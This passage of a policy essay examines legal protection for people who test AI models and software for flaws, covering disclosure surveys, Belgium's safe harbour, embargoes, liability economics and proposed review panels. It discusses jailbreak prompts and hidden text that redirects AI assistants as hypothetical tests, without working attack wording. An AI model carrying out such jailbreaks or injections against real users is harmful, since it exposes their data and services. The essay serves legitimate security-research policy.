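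In the same survey, 60% of respondents gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Respondents mostly reported their findings anyway, and the group concluded that fear of legal action was not a barrier in itself, though it could push researchers away from their usual way of reporting. The survey probably overstates how often researchers report, because those who hide findings out of fear are unlikely to answer it. The group advertised it through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected to hear mainly from people who already knew about disclosure.

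In the 2017 survey, one respondent had "sat on a vuln for a decade", and another had destroyed the research notes. Others gave their findings anonymously to a journalist or published without a name. Threats sometimes backfired, and at least one researcher published because a company had tried to stop it. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes an interview study in which researchers likewise went through intermediaries or did not publish at all. Vander Geeten (2024), who works at Belgium's cybersecurity agency, adds that a company's disclosure policy may be too narrow to cover what a researcher has found, which leaves an honest researcher with nowhere safe to report it.

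The 2016 survey suggests a different cause for early publication. More than a quarter of the researchers had published a flaw because the vendor missed a deadline, and another 20% had considered it. Although 95% expected the vendor to tell them when it had fixed the problem, only 58% had heard back. Only 15% expected money. Legal protection would do little for a researcher whose emails go unanswered, and a company that adopts a generous safe harbour without hiring anyone to read the reports should expect researchers to publish some of its flaws.

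### Belgium's report counts

Belgium is the obvious place to look for the effect of a statute, because its safe harbour for uninvited testers has been in force since February 2023. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Annual Report 2023* counts 98 coordinated disclosures for that year. The Centre's *Key figures 2025* (2026) lists 219 "disclosed vulnerabilities" for 2025, more than twice the 2023 figure.

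The rise fits the idea that a statutory safe harbour brings out reports, but doesn't prove it. There is no 2022 figure to compare with 2023, and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, which gave the change from the previous year for many of its 2023 totals, didn't give it for this one. The two totals also have different labels, so the agency may have counted different things. Reporting of every kind was growing too. According to the Centre's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026), reports of security incidents rose by almost 70% in 2025, partly because new EU rules obliged more organisations to make them. Companies that had just set up a desk to report incidents may have started using it to report vulnerabilities as well.

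The Belgian agency also runs an annual event at which registered participants attack selected federal systems with the government's consent. Belga News Agency's *Ethical hackers expose record number of public service vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that 71 participants, 32 of them students, found 96 separate flaws in two weeks at the 2025 event. Participants found 84 in 2024. If the agency included those 96 in its total of 219, only 123 came from outside the event over the whole year.

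By that measure, inviting testers looks far more productive than a statute, since a few dozen people with clear permission and a deadline found nearly half as many flaws in a fortnight as the national total for a year. But the organisers chose the systems, and participants had no reason to look anywhere else. The statute is valuable because it helps people find flaws at organisations that would never have held such an event, and a simple count does not give those flaws extra weight.

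### What carries over to AI

The American surveys covered legal threats, but the most common penalty for testing a hosted model is losing the account. A survey limited to lawsuits would miss most of the penalties testers face.

AI testers also differ from hackers. Many who test chatbots are language researchers, social scientists or artists from outside the security community. They may worry less about legal risk than hackers do because they have never heard of the CFAA, or more because they have no lawyer and no colleagues with experience of it. Some of what they find, such as biased advice, would not have counted as a vulnerability in either survey. None of the percentages can therefore be applied to AI testers.

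The evidence about AI testers is mostly testimony. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a conference talk on the proposal he and his colleagues made that year, Longpre (2024) said that researchers without connections at leading AI companies feared losing their accounts and, in some cases, their chances of a job there. He had spoken to many of them, but a talk can't show how common the fear is. The best-documented example of an AI test being scaled back is still the Baidu test in the Copyright Office's record, and part of the reason was account suspensions, not legal threats.

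That is only one example, but it suggests that a promise to keep researchers' accounts open might produce more research on hosted models than a promise not to sue.

### A tester's sums

A tester might not apply for authorisation even where a government offers it. Suppose, hypothetically, that an application takes $8,000 worth of the tester's time, is certain to succeed, and removes all legal risk. Applying is worthwhile if the chance of legal action, multiplied by what that action would cost, exceeds $8,000. The break-even chance is 16% if a dispute would cost $50,000 and 0.8% if it would cost $1 million.

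Applications sometimes fail, which raises the break-even chance. If a refused applicant loses the $8,000 and faces the same risk as before, the break-even chance is $8,000 divided by the product of the dispute's cost and the share of applications that succeed. The table uses the success rates of the academics (39%) and independents (10%) who wrote to companies in the 2017 study. A government might approve a larger or smaller share.

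| Cost of legal action | Every application succeeds | 39% succeed | 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 16% | 41% | Never worth applying |
| $1 million | 0.8% | 2% | 8% |

The actual risks are probably below most of these figures. Two of the 110 researchers in the 2017 survey, or 1.8%, had ever been defendants. If each respondent had done ten projects, the risk would be about 0.2% per project, which is too low to justify applying for permission even when the loss is $1 million. A threatening letter is much more likely than a lawsuit, but usually costs much less. Self-interest alone would lead most testers of ordinary products either to test without permission or not to test at all.

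Whether researchers test without legal protection or drop the test depends on how the value of the test compares with the expected cost of legal action. Suppose a researcher values a finding at $5,000 and sees a 5% chance of legal action. If the action would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $2,500, so the researcher tests without permission. If it would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000. Legal protection at $8,000 would also cost more than the finding is worth, so the researcher doesn't test. With a class exemption or a safe harbour that needs no application, the researcher would run the test, provided they trusted the protection.

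The same calculation is more favourable for an institution that tests often. If one authorisation covers ten tests, the cost per test falls to $800, and the break-even chances fall to 1.6% and 0.08%.

The arithmetic leaves out delay, lost accounts and the legal risk of applying. The provider may replace a chatbot during the eight months a tester waits to test it, and in the meantime any flaw stays open to anyone else who finds it. The tester might also pay the $8,000 and still lose access to their account. If the provider refuses permission in writing, the tester has received the kind of notice that strengthens a claim of unauthorised access.

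A prison sentence has no sensible dollar value. Few people would accept even a very small chance of conviction for running Test C, so the sum is no guide in that case.

This calculation also includes only the tester's own gains and losses. If a flaw would let criminals steal the email from a million accounts, nearly all the benefit of finding it goes to other people. This is the main economic argument for a government to make protection free or automatic, or to pay the cost of applying for it.

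### What each route makes a tester report

Some forms of protection require a report and others don't, which changes what a sensible tester does after finding something.

| Route | Duty to report | A tester who finds a flaw and tells nobody |
|---|---|---|
| US prosecution policy | None stated | Can still qualify, with less evidence of good faith |
| US copyright exemption for security research | None stated | Can still qualify, with less evidence of good faith |
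| Belgian statute | To the organisation and the agency, within 24 and 72 hours | Loses the protection |
| Portuguese statute | Immediately | Loses the protection |
| HackerOne's AI statement | To the company, while its programme is active | Falls outside the promise |
| EU Code of Practice | Under the company's disclosure procedure | Risks losing the protection |
| UK testing authorisation | Not yet set | Not yet set |

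In the United States, an uninvited tester who reports a flaw gains some evidence of good faith but also reveals their name to a possible plaintiff. A tester who thinks the company is hostile may reasonably decide that staying silent is safer. In Belgium, reporting is safer than staying silent until the reporting deadline passes, because testers gain legal protection by reporting promptly.

Once the deadline has passed, the law stops encouraging people to report a flaw and instead rewards silence, even though the flaw is just as dangerous. The deadline might be justified if it speeds up repairs, but a rule that kept some protection for late reports would bring in more of them. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (2025) avoids the problem by advising participants in its hacking event to inform the organisation and the agency immediately.

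A sandbox sends information to the supervising authority and perhaps no further, so the flaw will probably be repaired in that one product.

### Where an AI flaw can go

A tester who finds a flaw in a single chatbot would naturally report it to the developer first. It can be hard to know where to send the report, because OpenAI and Anthropic both separate ordinary security flaws from model misbehaviour. A security team may turn away a tester who reports a jailbreak, and to the tester this looks much like the unanswered emails that led researchers to publish in 2016.

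An intermediary can help when the developer is unresponsive or the tester wants to stay anonymous. In the United States, the main intermediary for software is VINCE, an online platform at Carnegie Mellon that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses to pass reports to vendors. Belgium's agency accepts reports even about organisations that have no policy of their own. Both are meant for security flaws, so they are better suited to reporting the hidden text in Test B than a jailbreak or a biased answer.

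Gold Eagle, the newest American reporting channel, handles flaws that people find with AI in software such as a web browser or the software on a bank's server, rather than flaws in AI models themselves. The White House set up this clearinghouse in 2026 under Executive Order 14409, and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it together. According to Mondaq, it checks that reported flaws are real, removes duplicates, and passes the reports to vendors through VINCE. It is also meant to decide which repairs are urgent and get the fixes to companies and agencies quickly.

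A tester with a jailbreak therefore has no clear place in Gold Eagle. CISA advises people to keep using VINCE for traditional reports, so a person who found a flaw in an AI assistant by hand would probably do better to start there.

Gold Eagle's legal protection is also of limited use to testers. Participating companies may be able to rely on the 2015 law that shields those who share threat information, but that law does not excuse an unlawful test, and a complaint about biased answers would hardly count as threat information. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so anyone planning to rely on it needs to check whether Congress renewed it. If it has lapsed, participants would depend on contract terms or on whatever policy the administration adopted.

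The number of flaws may be the bigger problem. AI now finds software flaws faster than organisations can repair them, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August 2026 for "ruthless prioritization". No organisation will give priority to an embarrassing but harmless jailbreak. If researchers still behave as they did in 2016, longer repair queues will lead to more missed deadlines and more flaws published before they are fixed.

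The FLARE-AI proposal of 2026 would create a dedicated reporting system for AI flaws, covering biased answers as well as leaking mailboxes. Such a system would help most when an honest finder has no obvious place to report a flaw. It would not remove the legal risk of reporting, and evidence that is illegal to possess would need separate rules.

### Embargoes

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date, normally so that the vendor can fix it. The case for embargoes has become stronger because attackers now exploit flaws sooner after disclosure, which leaves users less time to protect themselves. The Belgian agency reported that in 2025 the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell to five days, and that attackers used nearly a third of flaws within 24 hours.

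Those figures come from software that each customer has to update. The provider of a hosted chatbot can change it once for everybody, which is a reason for a shorter embargo than the 90 days common for software, although retraining a model to resist a whole family of prompts may take longer than adding a filter for one of them. When a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer cannot fix every copy. An embargo then gives the people who run the model time to add their own filters, and after that it mostly protects the developer's reputation.

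An attacker can also use a published jailbreak prompt immediately by pasting it into the chatbot. A tester can reduce the danger by publishing the kind of weakness and the failure rate but withholding the exact wording, though this makes the result harder for other researchers to check.

Critics of long embargoes also have a fair point. FedScoop reported in 2016 that some researchers argued the threat of publication is sometimes the only reason a vendor repairs a flaw. Belgium's 90-day rule and the EU Code's 30 business days preserve that threat, but Anthropic's wait for written notice removes it because it has no end date.

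### Flaws that several developers share

Embargoes are hardest to manage when one attack works on several companies' models. As Longpre described in his talk, the finder has to track down individual employees at each company and may not know which other products use a model with the same weakness. Academics also want to post a result before a rival does, so they are willing to wait less time. A shared register of who reported first would give them less reason to rush.

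Ordinary software had the same trouble with a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic for a large part of the internet. FedScoop recalls that too many organisations depended on OpenSSL for anyone to warn them all before the flaw became public. The NTIA's working groups responded in 2016 with guidelines on how several parties can coordinate their handling of flaws, which NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process* lists with the survey. Only about one in three of the companies surveyed considered whether their suppliers had procedures for handling flaws, or required them to. AI products have similar supply chains. A shop's AI assistant, for example, may run on a model that the shop did not build and can't repair.

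Each extra developer adds another deadline. Suppose five companies share a flaw, and one fixes it in a week and announces the fix. Attackers can read the announcement and try the same prompt on the other four. If the tester waits for the slowest company, the fastest company's users learn nothing for months. A single date for everyone, or a coordinator with the authority to set one, would be better. Under Belgium's rules, the agency can partly play that role by allowing or refusing publication, but it has no such power over developers or researchers elsewhere.

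The legal risk also grows with the number of companies that receive the report. One company's safe harbour does not bind the other four, and each of them learns from the report that somebody has been attacking its model. A coordinator can find the right addresses and keep the tester's name out of the correspondence, but it can't consent to the testing on the companies' behalf, so a tester who confirmed the attack on all five services may still have broken five contracts.

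## Which forum and procedure suits which test?

No single body can give a tester everything they need, so the best forum depends on which laws the test might break and how much harm it could do.

### The bodies compared

| Body | When it decides | How long it takes | What it knows | Whom it binds | Public reasons? | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | After the test | Months or years | Evidence from both sides | The parties; lower courts follow appeal courts | Usually | Appeal to a higher court |
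| Prosecutor | After the test, before any charge | Up to five years for most US federal crimes | Police evidence and the tester's records | Nobody else; companies can still sue | For the policy, rarely for one case | Fight the charge at trial |
| Company | After the test, or before it for invited testers | Minutes to suspend an account, perhaps months to approve a test | Its own system and logs | Itself | Rarely | Internal appeal, if there is one |
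| Independent reviewer (mostly proposed) | Before the test, or after a suspension | Days or weeks, if well staffed | The tester's plan and what the company shares | Companies that have agreed | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
| National cybersecurity centre (Belgium) | After the tester's report | Up to 90 days on publication | The flaw, and both sides' accounts of it | The tester, on publication; courts decide on offences | Not as a rule | Administrative courts |
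| Rulemaking agency (US Copyright Office) | Before the test | About 16 months, every three years | Written evidence and hearings | Courts, on one copyright ban | Yes, at length | Court review, or a new petition |
| Minister (UK) | Before the test | No limit in the Act | The applicant's plans and officials' advice | Prosecutors and courts, on listed offences | No duty to give them | Judicial review |
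| Sandbox authority (EU) | Before the product's release | Three months to answer an application | The system, in detail | Itself, and perhaps other regulators taking part | Only if the company agrees | Depends on national law |

The bodies that know most about a test usually have the least power to bind others. A company can see every prompt a tester sent, but its permission covers only its own systems. An appeal court's ruling can protect thousands of later testers, but the judges see only the evidence that two parties chose to present, long after the test. The US Copyright Office explains its decisions so fully that its 2024 refusal gave testers a useful argument, whereas a company's rejection of one application usually teaches the next applicant nothing.

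Independent reviewers could act as quickly as a company while keeping some distance from its interests. Longpre and colleagues point to two earlier proposals. In 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models suggested a board to review researchers' requests for deeper access to models. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager suggested a dedicated access channel for researchers, with an independent third party reviewing who could use it.

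Sandboxes remain a poor fit for outside testers, even though draft EU rules would also admit systems undergoing significant changes, as CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* explains. The draft would require authorities to publish annual reports on their sandboxes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*, and outsiders might learn something from these.

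A sandbox may also protect its participants less than it seems to. Genicot (2025) doubts that the AI Act can always stop authorities from using their powers under other EU or national laws, and thinks legislators would have to amend those laws to make the participants' exemption from fines effective.

### When advance rules work better than lawsuits

Economists have a standard way of comparing rules applied beforehand with liability afterwards. It comes from Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. Four factors should decide the choice:

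- whether the authority or the people creating the risk know more about it
- whether those people could pay for the harm they might do
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Liability works well when people understand their own risks better than officials do, because each person can choose suitable precautions. It can also be cheaper than regulation, since legal proceedings start only after harm occurs, while a regulator also spends money checking people who cause none. But legal cases are expensive. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

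People who own little, or who expect to escape detection, have less reason to fear a lawsuit. Economists call someone who couldn't pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this idea to frontier AI and cites strong evidence of the problem from studies of environmental damage. Compulsory insurance can help when insurers charge riskier customers more, because those customers then pay for the risk before an accident happens. But premiums would add to independent testers' expenses, and some could not afford them.

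Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses the comparison in symbols. If a person spends x on precautions, an accident causing harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The socially optimal spending is the x that minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm.

A person who fears only a lawsuit will instead minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that the victim sues and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm, h, and the person's total assets, y. They will take too little care if q is less than 1 or the harm exceeds their assets.

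A regulator can require precautions without suing anyone, but in the basic model it doesn't know how much harm each person might do, so it sets one standard that suits the average person. As a result, less dangerous people take too many precautions and more dangerous people take too few.

Shavell finds that liability alone is best when people can always pay for the harm they cause and would always be sued for it, while regulation alone is best when lawsuits pose very little threat to them. Between those extremes, using both is best. The regulator can then usually set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous people to do more than the rules require.

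The three tests fit these cases fairly well:

- **Test A:** A few hundred jailbreak prompts might cost a chatbot company $200 in computing and staff time. Most testers could pay that, and the company can usually identify them through their accounts, so liability is a sufficient restraint.
- **Test B:** Suppose a badly designed test of hidden text causes $100,000 of damage, the tester owns $40,000, and there is an even chance that anyone traces the page to its author. The expected bill is half of $40,000, or $20,000, which is only a fifth of the harm. This favours some advance rules with liability behind them.
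- **Test C:** No payment could undo the release of an abuse image, and nobody is likely to notice a test on a private computer. This favours control in advance.

### Where the theory fits badly

Shavell was writing about people who create a danger, such as factory owners who pollute. In AI testing, the flaw is already in the company's product, and the tester is trying to find it. A test can cause harm too, but most of its benefit goes to people who never hear of the tester, so rules designed to restrain polluters will discourage too many tests.

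Shavell distinguishes between strict liability, where people pay for any harm they cause, and negligence, where they pay only if they were careless. Under negligence, careful people don't pay for the harm they still cause, so they do too much of the risky activity. Although this is a problem with factories, it may be an advantage for security testing.

Suppose a test is worth $3,000 to a researcher and $50,000 to the public. Precautions cost $1,000 and leave an expected harm of $2,500. Under strict liability, the researcher faces both costs, $3,500 in total, and drops the test. Under a negligence rule, careful researchers are not liable, so the researcher faces only the $1,000 cost and runs the test, and the public is far better off. A safe harbour for good faith works much like a negligence rule, which is a strong argument for making good faith a full defence rather than just a reason for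 leniency.

Courts can also misjudge how careful someone was. According to the economic literature, such mistakes can lead people to take excessive precautions. A tester who fears a mistaken ruling might run too few trials to answer the question, or none.

The theory also assumes that injured people sue to recover their losses. In AI testing, the likely plaintiff may be the company whose product has the flaw, and it may care more about keeping the flaw quiet than about recovering money. Shavell recognises that people's reasons for suing often differ from society's reasons for allowing lawsuits. Researchers can also be held liable for a clumsy test, but users can't sue them for failing to look for a flaw.

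Knowledge is also more divided than the basic model assumes. A tester knows what they plan to type but may not know that the prompts could crash the service. A cybersecurity agency may know from other reports that one kind of hidden text spreads between AI assistants. Shavell extends the model to cover a fact that only the regulator knows, and finds that regulation can then correct people who underestimate the danger. That would justify warning testers in advance about particular methods, but not requiring every tester to ask permission.

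### Frequent tests justify detailed rules

A legislature that protects testers must also decide how much to spell out in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content is settled before people act, with standards, which a court interprets afterwards. "Use only your own accounts" is a rule, and "act in good faith" is a standard.

Rules take more work to write than standards because somebody has to research and settle the details first, but standards take more work to use because each person needs advice on what they mean and each court has to interpret them again. Rules are therefore worth writing when the same conduct recurs often. Kaplow adds that people who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to obey it.

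If a detailed rule on testing chatbots costs $250,000 more to write than a vague standard but saves each tester $500 in legal advice, it is cheaper overall once more than 500 people have used it. Many people write jailbreak prompts, so a rule for Test A would probably have more than 500 users quickly. A dozen organisations running Test C would save only $6,000 between them.

The UK government therefore need not write a long rulebook for a dozen testers, though Test C may still need some advance control. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers set conditions for each tester individually, and on Kaplow's reasoning they should put most of the detail in those conditions. The regulations could then concentrate on what every tester needs to know, such as how to apply and what happens after a breach.

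Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is settled from how detailed it is. A rule can be settled in advance and still be very simple, like Belgium's 24-hour deadline for the first notice. But such a simple rule catches some people it shouldn't, including a careful tester who reports on the second day.

### Test A: standing permission and an independent appeal

For ordinary jailbreak prompts, the best route is a company's published permission that both promises not to sue and protects the tester's account. In the United States, the Justice Department's charging policy, *Van Buren* and the Copyright Office's reasoning already reduce the legal risk, but none of them stops the company from closing the account.

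Someone independent should hear appeals against account suspension, because the company has an interest in suppressing embarrassing results. The reviewer would need to decide only whether the logs and research plan show good-faith testing. Longpre and colleagues proposed this in 2024, but most companies have not offered it voluntarily, so legislators may have to require it of the largest developers.

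An independent reviewer should approve in advance any test that seeks working malware or instructions for a biological weapon, because the model's answer could itself do serious harm. The delay is easier to justify for these tests than for others because relatively few people have a good reason to run them.

### Test B: a public exemption with notice

Test B needs a public body because it involves two firms and neither can consent for the other. The best candidate is a national cybersecurity agency, which can warn several firms at once and keep the tester's name confidential.

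The law should exempt testers in advance if they use their own accounts, fill them with invented data and hide only harmless instructions, such as one telling the assistant to add a nonsense word to its answer. Anyone who goes further should remain liable. Belgium comes closest to this, though it decides afterwards whether the tester met the conditions. The CFAA has no equivalent.

The exemption should not cover hidden text aimed at strangers' assistants. The strangers haven't agreed to take part, and the tester can't know what their assistants have permission to do. A researcher who needs realistic conditions could recruit volunteers and obtain written permission from the firms whose services the assistants use.

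### Test C: named authorisation

Test C needs a minister's decision in advance, because a tester who wrongly assumes a defence applies could go to prison. There should also be few testers, which removes the main practical objection to approving them one by one.

Britain's new offence of making or possessing a generator of child sexual abuse images will strengthen the case for advance exemptions once it comes into force. Under the UK government's published text of the Act, directors and managers are personally guilty if their organisation commits the offence with their consent or connivance. The offence also covers what British organisations do abroad, so a charity could not avoid it by running the test on a foreign server. Few boards would approve such work if they had to prove afterwards that it prevented crime.

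Authorisation could be useful for more than tests of ordinary commercial models. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can permit organisations to possess image generators to find out what the generators can do. The IWF, for example, might study a tool that offenders had built and tell the developer of the original model how the offenders had altered it.

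Until ministers make the regulations, nobody should run Test C in Britain. Independent researchers there and in the United States should use only indirect methods that produce no illegal images.

### Does advance approval favour established institutions?

Advance authorisation probably favours established organisations over independent researchers. CARE, a British Christian charity, expected the new power to let the technology industry and child protection charities test safeguards, but its *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) did not mention independent researchers. In the 2017 study of requests to companies, academics also fared better than independent researchers.

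Officials have a reason to choose famous institutions, because they will face public criticism for approving a bad tester, while hardly anyone will notice if they reject a good one. Fees could make this worse. The *Delegated powers memorandum* would let ministers charge for monitoring as well as authorisation, and a fee that is trivial for a large AI company could keep out a small charity. The government could reduce the problem by scaling fees to applicants' income and publishing reasons for refusals.

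For Test C, some bias towards institutions is worth accepting, because the test needs secure storage and support for staff, which most individuals can't provide. For Test A, that bias is a nearly decisive objection, because a system that approved only universities would have shut out the artist who showed that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures.

### Do advance rules go out of date?

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI systems change and behave unexpectedly after release, so even sophisticated rules made in advance can't reliably account for the harm these systems will do. Companies replace models within months, while the Copyright Office considers new exemptions only every three years. An exemption limited to "online chatbots" in 2024 might not have covered the shopping agents of 2026.

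But *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* is about preventing and compensating harm from AI systems, and its argument applies less to rules for people who test them. A rule requiring testers to use their own accounts and made-up data, and to stop if they see somebody else's messages, would have made as much sense for the chatbots of 2023 as for today's agents. Rules about conduct last longer than rules that list models or techniques. If new models' behaviour is hard to predict, that is also a reason to allow more testing after release.

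The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* gives the pace of change in AI as a reason for putting the testing scheme in regulations, which ministers can amend faster than an Act. The Home Office could go further by authorising organisations and methods rather than particular models. An approved charity would then send it a short notice before testing a new model, instead of making a fresh application each time.

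### Who loses when the decision comes later?

Judging a test only after it has been run favours people who are confident or rich. A security company with lawyers can run a test and argue about it later. A doctoral student on a visa may drop the same test because even a small chance of an accusation is too much, and the student's university may insist on dropping it.

Better procedural rules would help testers without requiring them to seek permission. A legislature could require the company to prove bad faith, let judges dismiss weak claims before expensive document searches begin, and make a losing company pay the tester's legal fees. Many American states already have similar rules, known as anti-SLAPP laws, for lawsuits that attack people over public speech. The proposed rules would help most with Test A, where a letter from a company's lawyers is more likely to silence people than the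 prospect of losing in court.

They would not help anyone who is too frightened to start, or a researcher whose university demands written clearance. These people need a document they can show before the test, and that need is the best argument for a mixed design.

### A standing exemption with notice

A legislature could exempt a whole class of tests and ask only for a short notice beforehand. Nobody would need approval, but cautious testers would have an official receipt. The procedure below is one possible design, with illustrative time limits:

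1. The legislature gives a cybersecurity agency the power to exempt described tests from hacking, copyright and contract claims.
2. The agency describes the class by conduct. Testers use their own accounts and invented data, do not try to crash a service, and do not seek material that is illegal to possess.
3. Before starting, the tester files a one-page notice online with the target, the method, the dates and a contact address. The agency sends a dated receipt.
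4. The agency has five working days to object on listed grounds, such as danger to a hospital. If it doesn't object, the test can go ahead.
5. The tester keeps a log, and stops if real people's data appears.
6. The tester reports any flaw to the provider and the agency. A late report may bring a small fine, but the exemption survives.
7. Every year the agency publishes the number of notices, objections and flaws, and updates the class.

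The EU already treats a regulator's silence as approval for some trials on the public. Advance notice also addresses Bernardo's worry that, under Portugal's law, intruders will claim to be researchers once caught, because a thief is unlikely to send an agency their name and target beforehand.

The agency should withhold test notices from the provider until the test is over, because a company that knew the dates could treat the tester's account differently. The agency would also have to keep the notices secure, since a list of planned attacks would interest criminals.

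People who find flaws by accident will not have filed a notice, so the law would have to state that a missing notice is not evidence of bad faith and leave all existing defences in place. Otherwise the exemption would imply that everyone outside it is breaking the law, as Perlmutter feared in 2024.

This design suits Test B best. It would be excessive for somebody trying ten jailbreak prompts, but a team planning to send a chatbot 50,000 automated prompts might find the receipt useful. The design would work only in the agency's country unless governments agreed to recognise one another's notices.

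### Quick independent review

A review panel could examine each proposal for the more dangerous version of Test A before the test begins. The tester would submit a two-page plan describing the question, the kinds of prompt, how the results will be stored and who is responsible. A panel member would first check the applicant's identity and sort proposals by how much harm a leaked answer could do. Low-risk plans could be approved the same day.

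For the rest, the company would have five working days to raise safety concerns. It could point out that a prompt might reveal a usable weapon design, but it could not object that the results might embarrass it. The panel would then approve the plan, approve it with conditions or refuse it, within ten working days and with written reasons. A different panel would hear appeals.

After approval, the company would mark the tester's account so that automatic systems did not suspend it. Staff could still watch the account and pause it if the tester went beyond the plan, but they would have to tell the panel why. After the test, the panel would publish a short summary without the dangerous details.

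The panel's power would come from contracts, so it would bind only the companies that joined. The signatories of the EU Code of Practice are the obvious companies to start with, because they have already promised not to retaliate against outside evaluators. If they let the panel choose some of those evaluators, they would remove the Code's main weakness for testers without waiting for a new law.

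Funding is the harder problem, because companies would probably have to pay for the panel, and reviewers who depend on them may become reluctant to approve projects the companies would find awkward. A fixed levy based on revenue would be safer than a fee for each case. The panel should also publish its approval rates for each company, so that outsiders could at least see if nearly all the successful applicants came from a few universities, or if one company's critics kept being rejected.
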